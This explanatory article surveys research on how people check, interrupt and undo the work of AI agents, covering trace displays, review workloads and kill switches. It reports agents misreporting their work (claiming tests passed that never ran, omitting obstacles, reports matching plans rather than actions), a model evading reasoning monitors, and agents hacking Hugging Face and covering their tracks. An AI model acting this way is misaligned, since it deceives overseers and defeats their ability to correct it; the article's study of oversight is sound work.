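| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The difference between 39% and 65% is six judgments out of 23. Each design had different tasks, so the difference could also be because the flowchart's errors were harder to spot. The reasons participants gave are more informative than the percentages.

People disagreed about which design they liked, but on average they ranked the specification first. Some found it confusing because it separated the facts from the order the agent found them in, and they opened the full trace more often with it than with the other two designs. The eight participants who also ranked the displays by how well they helped with checking put the full trace first, although participants overall liked it least.

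### Why a sensible process is weak evidence

Six of the twelve participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical." They were often right about the steps, but an agent can follow the right steps and still use a false price. For example, an agent comparing passes with daily tickets should look up both prices, multiply and subtract, and its steps can look the same if it invents the youth price.

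A sensible sequence of steps can be weak evidence that an agent's answer is right. Suppose, for illustration, that half of an agent's answers are right, and that 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones come from a sensible sequence of steps. Seeing such a sequence should raise a reader's confidence in the answer from 50% to only 54%, because 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54. Now suppose the reader instead checks whether the youth price appears on the aquarium's own page, and that it does for 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Finding the price there should raise the reader's confidence to 76%. In general, the more often wrong answers fail a check, the more a reader learns when an answer passes it.

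A list of requirements helps people make more informative checks. "Uses the official youth price" has a definite answer, whereas a reader asked "Does this look reasonable?" may just approve of the general approach. The specification also showed what the agent had been unable to find, which one participant preferred to the impression of confidence that the other designs gave.

Listing the agent's assumptions also helps readers find errors. A list of actions contains only what the agent did, so readers have to imagine the alternatives. An entry such as "Assumed that the family does not live in Washington" makes the alternative explicit, and a reader who knows where the family lives can tell whether the assumption is wrong.

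But a requirement's check mark can be wrong. The researchers deliberately followed the agent's version of events, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark.

### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

The third study tested a new interface built around the specification. The interface placed the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it lacked the information, and a red X meant that it had contradicted the requirement.

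Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers used Hedges' g to compare the results, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
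|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The figure of −0.65 can be reconstructed from the published averages. People who caught an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the new interface. The standard deviation, which measures the spread, was about 62 seconds, and −41/62 is roughly −0.67. Small samples tend to exaggerate such ratios, so Hedges' version multiplies the ratio by 1 − 3/(4f − 1), where f is the number of observations minus two. With 26 observations, the factor is 0.97, which gives −0.65.

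The averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the original trace and the same number with the new interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the original trace. In this sample, the new interface helped people catch errors sooner but didn't help them catch more, and it made them more confident when they missed one.

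Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

With 12 people, most of these effects are too uncertain to rely on. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large improvement. The interval for faster error-finding includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. These intervals may also be too narrow, because several of the judgments came from the same person. An experiment with two separate groups would need about 480 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18.

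Small studies are better for finding out how a design fails than for measuring how often it does. A few participants can show that a user can read a trace, follow its logic and still accept an invented price. Estimating how common this is, or testing whether a new display prevents it, requires many more participants.

### Do graphical interfaces speed up checking?

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in a 2025 talk that applications built on language models need graphical interfaces because people have to check what the models produce. He said people take in visual information more quickly and easily than text, so a good display lets them check more work in the same time.

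Zhang and colleagues' HANSEL picks out the pages that an agent relied on and shows them as working web pages, with the agent's search terms, filters and scroll position intact and the relevant parts outlined in red. If a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and the agent searches the wrong area, the user can see the location on the page, change it there and get the right results without starting again.

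Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half with the HANSEL interface and half with an ordinary display of the agent's answer, its step-by-step record and links to its sources. When they reached the correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the ordinary display. They also found checking easier with HANSEL. They finished half of their successful HANSEL checks without leaving the interface, whereas with the ordinary display they often repeated the agent's search in their own browser.

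Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted a correct one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some participants checked that the agent had taken the expected actions but didn't look closely at whether it had taken them correctly.

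These results support Karpathy on speed, and saving time is useful even if accuracy stays the same, because people may skip a check that takes too long. The results don't show that the pictures caused the gain, because HANSEL also selects the evidence and lets people interact with it, and either feature could explain the improvement. The flowchart in the Microsoft study was the most diagram-like of the three designs, yet it took as long as the citation text and had the lowest catch rate. A picture of the ticket page helps a buyer find a wrong date if the date is in the picture, but a diagram with a box labeled "Select date" is just as graphical and leaves out the date itself.

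HANSEL's selection can leave out pages that matter. On the 96 runs that Zhang and colleagues had marked by hand, it found 86% of the pages that mattered, and 80% of the pages it chose were relevant. If an error is on a page it leaves out, the reader sees a tidy set of evidence without the error. But missing evidence can also be a useful sign. When asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, one agent answered from general knowledge instead of a page it had visited. HANSEL would have no evidence page to show for that answer, which should make a reader suspicious.

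### What agents leave out of their own reports

Many users read only the message the agent writes when it finishes, not the screenshots or diagrams. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a final message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

That figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The typical session had 59 actions, and its report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so even an honest report of that length could cover only about 7% of the actions. Readers don't need a list of all 59 actions, so coverage matters less than whether the claims are true and include what the reader needs to know.

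Some of the claims had no supporting evidence. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched test files but never run a test. Another reported that it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project, when it had only looked at existing material. The study can't establish how common this is, because the model that judged most of the difficult claims agreed poorly with a human reader and gave the agents credit much more often than the human did.

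Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done (a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). When an agent followed its plan, its report tended to match its actions. The study compared plans, logs and reports by reducing each to a sequence of six kinds of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. The measure is coarse because each report made only about four claims. Developers were no more likely to rework the code when an agent had departed from its plan, so departing was not a fault in itself. But someone who approved the plan and then reads a report that matches it has little reason to suspect that the agent did something else.

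Newer models can report their work less fully than older ones. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the two models the company released in November 2026. According to the report, they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. If the obstacle is a missing file, a user who isn't told about it won't know to supply the file and may rely on an analysis done without it.

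OpenAI shelved an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests. The decision shows that a company can measure this kind of failure and hold back a model because of it.

A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable record. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to the safety report that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. A person who checks only the reasoning could therefore miss what the model did.

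An agent can also omit things from its report even if it has no tendency to conceal them. OpenAI acknowledges that when summaries replace earlier parts of a long session, they can lose details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. A model can't report those details if they are no longer in its prompt. OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra a way to keep notes throughout a session in Codex.

### Records that the agent doesn't write

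Every tool call and its result pass through the harness, so it can save an exact copy of both. This record is better than the model's own account, which depends on what the model retains, what it includes and what its training has rewarded it for writing.

In the failed pizza order, the agent's text listed three items, while a saved copy of the cart page would have shown two. In Zhou and colleagues' travel task, the agent's list of actions misstated a date that the screenshot showed.

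If the agent runs a script, such a log may contain the command but not everything the script changed. The log also can't show why the agent acted, and it is far too long for most people to read. The agent's summary is therefore still useful as a guide to the log, as long as readers can trace each claim to its evidence.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend treating claims about actions differently from claims about outcomes. The software can link "I edited the payment form" to the edit, and it should link "All tests pass" to the test run that established it. If the log contains no test run, the interface can mark the claim as unverified. They also recommend showing which planned steps have no matching action and which actions were never in the plan, since reports tend to obscure these differences.

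For the museum visit, "I bought two tickets for Saturday" would link to a saved copy of the museum's confirmation page. Hossain and colleagues used the same idea for a single pending action, and here it is applied to finished work. Nobody has yet shown that such links raise the share of errors people catch in finished runs, and the results for HANSEL and the Microsoft interface are a reason not to assume they do.

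### Waits of a minute or two

How much a user wants from a trace also depends on how long the agent takes. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents about waits lasting from several seconds to a few minutes. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But watching felt like a waste of time, and most found the traces illegible. Eleven switched to other work during such waits, and some came back much later than they intended.

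Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's chat. The panel follows the run and lists decisions that the agent has made without instructions from the user, along with ideas the user might want to explore. Someone building a tool for organizing potluck dinners might see that the agent has chosen a formula for the number of dishes. The user can ask Sidecar about the formula and draft a correction, but Sidecar can't itself change the agent's work.

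This is a live version of the list of assumptions in the Microsoft interface, so a user can correct a questionable assumption during the run, before the agent builds anything more on it.

Sixteen people made short videos or small web applications with and without Sidecar. The typical wait was a little over a minute. With Sidecar, participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. They also felt less distracted and more involved, and six noticed unwanted decisions by the agent while it was still running. One pointed out that noticing such a decision can justify stopping a run early.

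The panel also made the work more mentally demanding, raising the median rating for mental demand from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Participants welcomed suggestions about the next step, but found it a burden to get several in quick succession or to get suggestions about problems that might come up later. A designer who didn't write code had no use for decisions about algorithms and wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts and spacing.

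Many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code, which is risky if Sidecar fails to flag an error. Pu and colleagues did not plant any errors, so they couldn't measure how many errors participants caught. Participants may also have stayed on task because they were sharing their screens with a researcher. Sidecar held their attention for about 15 minutes, but over a full working day people may be less willing to use a panel that doubles the mental effort of every short wait.

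### Coming back to a long run

Most of the people in Microsoft's first study wanted to do something else during longer runs and review the work later, but they found it hard to catch up. One said it was difficult to go back after missing a point, and three wanted to see more clearly how a revised plan differed from the previous one.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's advice for developers whose agents work unattended. The final report should make sense to someone who hasn't followed the progress updates, without abbreviations or jargon left over from the agent's reasoning. The agent should make reasonable assumptions if the user can reverse them, state them and keep working. It should stop before destructive actions and for decisions that belong to the user. Developers can also let it ask a question while it continues with work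 that doesn't depend on the answer. These instructions make the report more useful, but it is still the model's own account of its work.

A display for a returning ticket buyer could combine the specification with records from the software:

| What you asked for | What the saved confirmation page shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Two adult tickets | 2 × adult | Met |
| This Saturday | Sunday, June 14 | Contradicted |
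| No more than $60 in total | $58 | Met |
| The museum's own website | No seller named | Unknown |

Below the table, the software could list assumptions, such as that the buyer didn't want the special exhibition. The middle column matters most because the last one can be wrong. If a model fills in the last column and has misread "this Saturday", it will put "Met" beside the wrong date. A buyer who sees only a green check mark will probably believe it, but one who sees "this Saturday" next to "Sunday, June 14" can catch the mistake.

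People who find an error usually want to fix it without losing the rest of the work. Four of the twelve participants in Microsoft's first study asked to go back to the step that had gone wrong, change it and let the agent continue from there. In an aquarium calculation, the user only has to replace one price, but if the agent has already paid for a museum ticket, undoing that step depends on whether the museum will take the ticket back.

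## Stopping, taking over and undoing

A person who notices a mistake while the agent is still working can pause the agent, send it a correction, take over by hand, or undo what it has already done. Each of these controls requires different software support.

Suppose someone is organizing a museum visit for six people. The organizer's agent keeps the schedule in a file, emails the other five people and buys the tickets. It delegates some of this work to subagents, including one that looks for tickets and another that writes the emails. Halfway through, the organizer sees that the agent is planning the visit for Sunday instead of Saturday.

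### Pausing and redirecting

A pause halts the run so that it can continue later from the same point. The harness stops running tool calls and requesting new responses from the model. It also has to keep the prompt and the results so far, or the agent would have to start again.

Actions already under way are harder to stop cleanly. The harness can usually kill a command on the user's own computer, but this may leave the job half done, for instance with 300 of 500 files moved. It can't recall a request that has already reached another company's server. If the organizer presses a stop key a second after the agent clicks "Pay now", the browser may stop loading even though the museum still charges the card. The agent then has no record of a successful payment and may pay again when it resumes. To prevent this, the software should check whether the payment went through, for example by opening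 the order history, before it lets the agent continue.

Each subordinate agent runs its own loop. Pausing only the lead agent stops it from handing out new work, but a subordinate that is already writing emails can still finish and send them. The harness therefore needs a list of all the agents it has started so that it can pause every one.

Redirecting an agent means sending it a message to change what it does next. The software needs somewhere to hold the message and a rule for when to add it to the prompt. Claude Code waits until the current tool calls have finished before adding it, so a user with an urgent correction should pause the agent first. A message is also less reliable than a pause, because the model can misread it or give it too little weight.

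If the organizer writes "Saturday, not Sunday" to the lead agent, the email agent still has Sunday in its prompt. The lead agent has to pass on the correction, or stop the email agent and start a new one with the right date.

### Sharing a browser with the agent

Sometimes doing a step by hand is quicker than explaining it. Magentic-UI displays the agent's browser beside the conversation and animates the agent's actions, so the user gets a preview of each one. As Mozannar and colleagues describe it, the user can step in at any point:

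1. The user pauses the task or starts using the browser, and the software hands over control immediately.
2. The interface displays a notice that the user is in control and should notify the agent of any changes.
3. The user makes the change. In one example, an employee whose agent is booking a shuttle to work picks a different seat.
4. The user describes the change in a message and lets the agent resume.

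The agent thus depends on the user's message to learn what happened. The current page can show some of this, such as which seat is now selected, but not what the user did on earlier pages or why. The approved plan can also mislead the agent. If a friend drops out and the organizer cuts the order to five tickets by hand, the plan still lists six. An agent that compares the page with the plan may add the sixth ticket back.

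Software could instead record the user's clicks and add them to the prompt, so the user wouldn't have to remember to report them. But people often take over to enter a password or card number, which the recording would have to leave out.

Some work already under way can continue after a takeover, just as it can after a pause. A click the agent made just before the handover may load a new page while the user is typing. Taking control of the browser also doesn't stop a subordinate agent that is working on files, so the software has to pause that agent too or lock whatever the user is changing.

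### Snapshots, version control and delays

To undo an action, software needs a copy of the earlier state, a history of changes, or a delay before the action takes effect.

Restoring a snapshot is the simplest way to undo an agent's work, but it returns everything to how it was at that moment. If the agent put the wrong date in the schedule at step 5 and correctly added everyone's train times at step 12, restoring the snapshot from before step 5 also removes the train times.

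Version control keeps a history of separate changes. With Git, the system most programmers use, a person can reverse the change an agent made in step 5 and keep the one from step 12, provided the two don't affect the same lines. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that companies can supervise agents with precautions they already take with human programmers, such as quick rollback through version control. Another precaution is to release new code to 1% of users first. This doesn't undo any harm to those users, but it means a faulty change affects far fewer people.

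The article also recommends giving each agent its own sandbox with only the information it needs. If the result is bad, the user deletes that copy of the agent and tries again. This is the cleanest way to undo an agent's work, because nothing outside the sandbox has changed. It works for writing code but much less well for errands such as buying a ticket, which an agent can't do inside a sandbox.

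Backups are useful only if they survive the agent's mistake. An agent with permission to delete backups can remove them along with the original data, so they should be stored where the agent's account can't change or delete them.

With delayed execution, the software accepts an action but waits before carrying it out. For example, an email stays in the outbox for ten minutes, or a deleted file stays in a trash folder for 30 days. Canceling during that time reverses the action completely. However, a delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and it holds up every step that depends on the result. Sending an invitation ten minutes late does no harm, but tickets may sell out while the payment for them is delayed.

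Whatever the method, the organizer should pause all the agents before undoing anything. Otherwise, the email agent may write Sunday back into the restored schedule. The software also has to find out whether any action that was under way has finished or failed, because until then it can't tell what there is to reverse.

### A file, an email and a payment

Now suppose the organizer notices the wrong date only after the agent has changed the schedule, emailed the group and paid $174 for six Sunday tickets. The museum doesn't refund or exchange tickets.

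| Action | What the organizer can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the date in the schedule | Restore the snapshot | Full reversal: the file is exactly as it was |
| The agent emailed five people about Sunday | Send a correction | Compensation: most people will come on the right day, but someone may miss the second email or have already canceled other plans |
| The agent paid $174 for Sunday tickets | Ask the museum for help, which it refuses | No remedy: the money is gone unless the group can go on Sunday after all |

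Compensation means taking a new action to make up for an earlier one that nobody can undo. The possible remedy depends on the circumstances as well as the type of action. If the museum gave refunds, a refund could compensate for the payment. If the software had held the email for ten minutes and the organizer had noticed in time, canceling it would have fully reversed the action. An email that revealed a friend's medical condition to the group would have no remedy, because a correction can't make people forget it.

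Irreversible actions are a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model made this estimate from individual tool calls. It did not see the whole job and could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo, so the share is probably higher for agents that send messages and buy things.

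### When people step in

The same study looked at how people supervised Claude Code, mostly between late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, approving nothing by hand. By around 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

Interruptions also increased with experience. Anthropic counted them per turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around ten sessions behind them interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

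The agent also stops itself. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, relayed by Kostov in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Claude Code pauses for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments.

A model sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. These were the most common:

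| Why people interrupted Claude | Why Claude stopped |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) | To offer a choice between approaches (35%) |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) | To gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) |
| They had enough help to continue alone (7%) | To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) | To request passwords, tokens or access (12%) |
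| To change the requirements (5%) | To get approval before acting (11%) |

The 5% who changed the requirements are some of the little direct evidence that people change their minds during a run.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Whether experienced users supervise better

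Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company sees this as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

The data show what people did, but not how many errors they caught or missed. Someone who interrupts 9% of turns might be stopping every bad run or might just be impatient. About a third of all interruptions supplied context or corrections. If that share also holds for experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in about 3% of turns, but the number of turns that needed such input is unknown.

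Switching to automatic approval could produce much of the increase by itself, because a user who no longer sees prompts can't object by refusing one. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when approval is automatic, and these rates stay fixed. With automatic approval in a fifth of turns, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21%, or 5%. With automatic approval in two-fifths of turns, it is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21%, or 9%. These rates would explain the whole increase without anyone becoming a better supervisor, but the gap between them is implausibly large. With rates of 3.75% and 10%, the overall figure would rise only from 5% to 6.25%, leaving most of the increase unexplained. Separate rates for the two modes would help settle the matter, but Anthropic doesn't give them.

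The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. These people may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, noting that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. This is a smaller concern for a typical turn, because the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and the user could check the result right afterward. It matters more for the longest 0.1% of turns, in which an agent can do much more. Those turns went from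 under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

The figures from Anthropic's employees make interruptions look even less useful as a measure of skill. Interventions per session fell, which Anthropic also presents as good news because people got better results with less need to step in. Anthropic may be right that both more and fewer interventions can be signs of good supervision, but if so, counting them can't show whether supervision is good.

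Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring results. It analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had a model rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. This is separate from experience with the tool, so an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert on a task. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts ended with a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4% of the time. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

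These differences suggest that knowing the subject helps people rescue a failing run. But the model rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude the user, so catching an error could make someone look like an expert. Trouble also counted only if the transcript contained evidence of it, such as a failed test or a complaint, so a session could count as a success despite an error that the user missed and no test detected.

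The February study therefore supports only the conclusion that people rely less on approving actions and more on interrupting as they gain experience with Claude Code. To learn whether they also catch more errors, researchers would have to plant mistakes in the work of new and experienced users and see who stops the agent in time. This question has become more important since February because Claude Code now starts most sessions in auto mode. New users now get far fewer approval prompts, so they have to know from the beginning when to interrupt.

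### Stops that don't depend on the model

A pause command works only if the agent obeys it. In September 2026, Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for Microsoft's own models. According to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*, the code would require the models to accept human interruption, correction and shutdown, and would forbid them to expand a task beyond what someone had authorized. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that any violation of the code would count as a failure, so an agent that ignored a stop command would have failed even if it finished the job.

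Microsoft has also begun to write tests for these behaviors. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report, describes one in which a model has to stop a file transfer without reversing completed actions on its own initiative. Separating stopping from undoing is sensible because a person who says "stop" wants nothing more to change while they decide what to do. If the agent has been moving files and deleting the originals, cleaning up the new folder could destroy the only copies.

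Microsoft calls the code a "north star", not a guarantee of how its models behave. It had not used the code to train any models when it published the draft, and planned to revise it after six weeks of public comment and apply it from 2027. The sample tests are synthetic conversations, and a model that writes "I have stopped" in one might still continue when it has real tools and an unfinished task.

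In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an emergency brake on AI that doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. In a post quoted in NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*, he wrote that companies must assume a model is compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to pause it or shut it down during a task. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that the controls would operate outside the model, so the brake would work even if the model didn't recognize its own mistake.

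The harness can already provide this kind of brake for a single agent on one computer, but stopping many agents is harder. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so shutting down one computer does not stop them. An agent that can run commands may also have started programs that keep running after its own loop ends. Companies are therefore experimenting with several layers of protection that detect suspicious behavior, stop the agents and shut down the computing resources they need.

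Software that detects suspicious behavior can stop an agent faster than a person can, but it will sometimes stop harmless work. Someone then has to find out which files the agent had already moved, which emails it had sent and whether a card had been charged.

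## What supervision demands of the supervisor

A person who takes over a half-finished job has to work out what state it is in. Engineers met this problem in power stations and chemical plants decades before AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, such as handling faults and unusual conditions, which can become harder when the operator no longer does the easier tasks.

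### Less practice, less awareness, more deference

Skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has spent a long time only watching the automatic controls may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over when something is wrong, and that takes more skill than normal running. Knowledge also fades without use, and people acquire it by acting and seeing what happens. The automated plants of 1983 relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and nobody could expect later operators to have the same skills.

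A person who only watches also loses track of what the system is doing, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The supervisor lacks situation awareness, an understanding of the current state of the job, and so reacts slowly or wrongly. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over from an automatic system in a hurry has no time to do this. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, so trying to watch harder helps little. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

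Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. If the system is usually right, agreeing saves effort and rarely has bad consequences, so people have less reason to check. Mitchell and colleagues add that people agree with an AI more often if they see its answer before forming their own, and that mental overload pushes them toward quick judgments. Bainbridge described an even more awkward situation, in which a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well.

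Losing track of an agent's work and losing the knowledge to judge it are problems that need different remedies. A supervisor who doesn't know what the agent did in the past hour needs a summary of it. Someone who no longer understands databases needs a refresher course, because even a perfect summary won't help them.

They also complicate the case for sending people fewer approval prompts. With fewer prompts, a supervisor can give each one more attention but gets less practice and sees less of the work. A developer who sees one prompt a day may read it carefully and still not know enough about the job to answer it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

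### What researchers have measured on agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply this history to AI agents and summarize their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can review it. So the user takes shortcuts, such as trusting fluent explanations. Because the agent does most of the thinking, the user also gets less practice at the task and becomes worse at judging the agent's work.

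The support for this account comes partly from agents and partly from other technologies:

| Claim | Evidence from elsewhere | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attention fades | Vigilance experiments; clinicians' responses to repeated computer alerts | The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell within a session; code reviewers approved more of agents' work over several months |
| People defer to the system | Studies of automated advice and chatbots | Most participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted flawed plans |
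| People lose track of the work | Process plants and aircraft | Developers became mentally distant from the code they had to review |
| Skills decline | Process plants; studies of sustained AI use | Mostly users' own reports |

The evidence from agents is fairly good on attention and deference but much weaker on lasting loss of skill. That loss is the most worrying part of the argument, because a programmer who has forgotten how a system works will not recover overnight, as a tired reviewer may. To test for such a loss, researchers would need to measure how well people find errors before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with people who did the same work by hand.

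Some of the evidence also concerns delegation, such as having a chatbot write an essay, rather than supervision. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions, but a difference during one task may not last. Someone who carefully checks an agent's work might stay in practice. It may be more accurate to say that delegating work degrades the skills needed to oversee it, and that the damage depends on how much real checking the person still does.

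Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), by the company's economists, reports that junior positions make up a shrinking share of its technical hiring. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise and implementation. If people develop judgment by doing the work, as Bainbridge argued, companies will eventually need another way to train those who supervise agents. The hiring figures don't show a shortage of such people yet.

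### More agents than one person can follow

Supervision also takes time. By August 2026, according to Wilmers and colleagues, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They estimate that even non-technical employees would have needed half the work week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that show what agents are doing and by monitoring chains of automated tasks, which the report calls "meta-work".

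Anthropic makes these agents and uses them more heavily than most companies, so an ordinary office will have less to read. But people don't necessarily spend the time an agent saves on checking its work. In an earlier Anthropic survey, the company's engineers and researchers reported spending slightly less time on each category of task and producing considerably more.

The load on a team of reviewers is easy to calculate:

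minutes of review per hour = agents × tool calls per agent per hour × share sent to review × minutes per review

If 50 agents each make 20 tool calls an hour, 10% of those calls go to a person, and each review takes two minutes, the reviews take 50 × 20 × 0.1 × 2 = 200 minutes per hour. That would keep more than three people busy without a break. One person who did nothing else could cover 15 agents.

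Suppose the company assigns one reviewer to all 50 agents anyway, and each agent waits for its answer. The reviewer can handle 30 requests an hour, which is enough for only 300 tool calls instead of 1,000, so the agents would work at less than a third of their normal speed. To restore that speed, the company could send the reviewer 3% of tool calls instead of 10%, or the reviewer could spend 36 seconds on each request instead of two minutes. Faster reviews are more tempting because they require no rule change and leave no obvious sign in the records. But participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took about 33 seconds per decision with the most helpful prompt, and they didn't have 50 agents to keep in mind.

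A reviewer also needs some spare time, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly two minutes, queueing theory gives an average wait of u / (1 − u) minutes before a review begins, where u is the share of the reviewer's time in use. The average wait is one minute at 50%, nine minutes at 90%, and 19 minutes at 95%. Sending 3% of the calls would fill the reviewer's whole hour, and the queue would keep growing.

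Two minutes can be enough to read a proposed action but may be too little to review it, because the reviewer also has to recall which job it belongs to, what the user wanted and what the agent has already done.

The expense gives companies a reason to cut back on review. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding about a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight accounted for 70–75% of the variable cost of running it, and the model's computing for 20–25%. These figures are second-hand and cover one kind of work, but they suggest that a company trying to save money will consider cutting review first.

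### Checking agents in a fly laboratory

An agent's errors aren't obvious even to experts with plenty of time. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, report on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. A team of biologists and computer scientists there turns ordinary laboratory tasks into repeatable tests for agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The team has advantages that most supervisors lack. It studies the agents' results and logs after the runs instead of supervising live work, and it knows roughly what the right answers are.

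In one task, agents had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. One agent produced a tidy file whose values fell within the permitted range, so it would have passed an automatic check. The team went through its work and found that it had used a single fly, whose speed happened to be close to the group's average, to represent the whole group.

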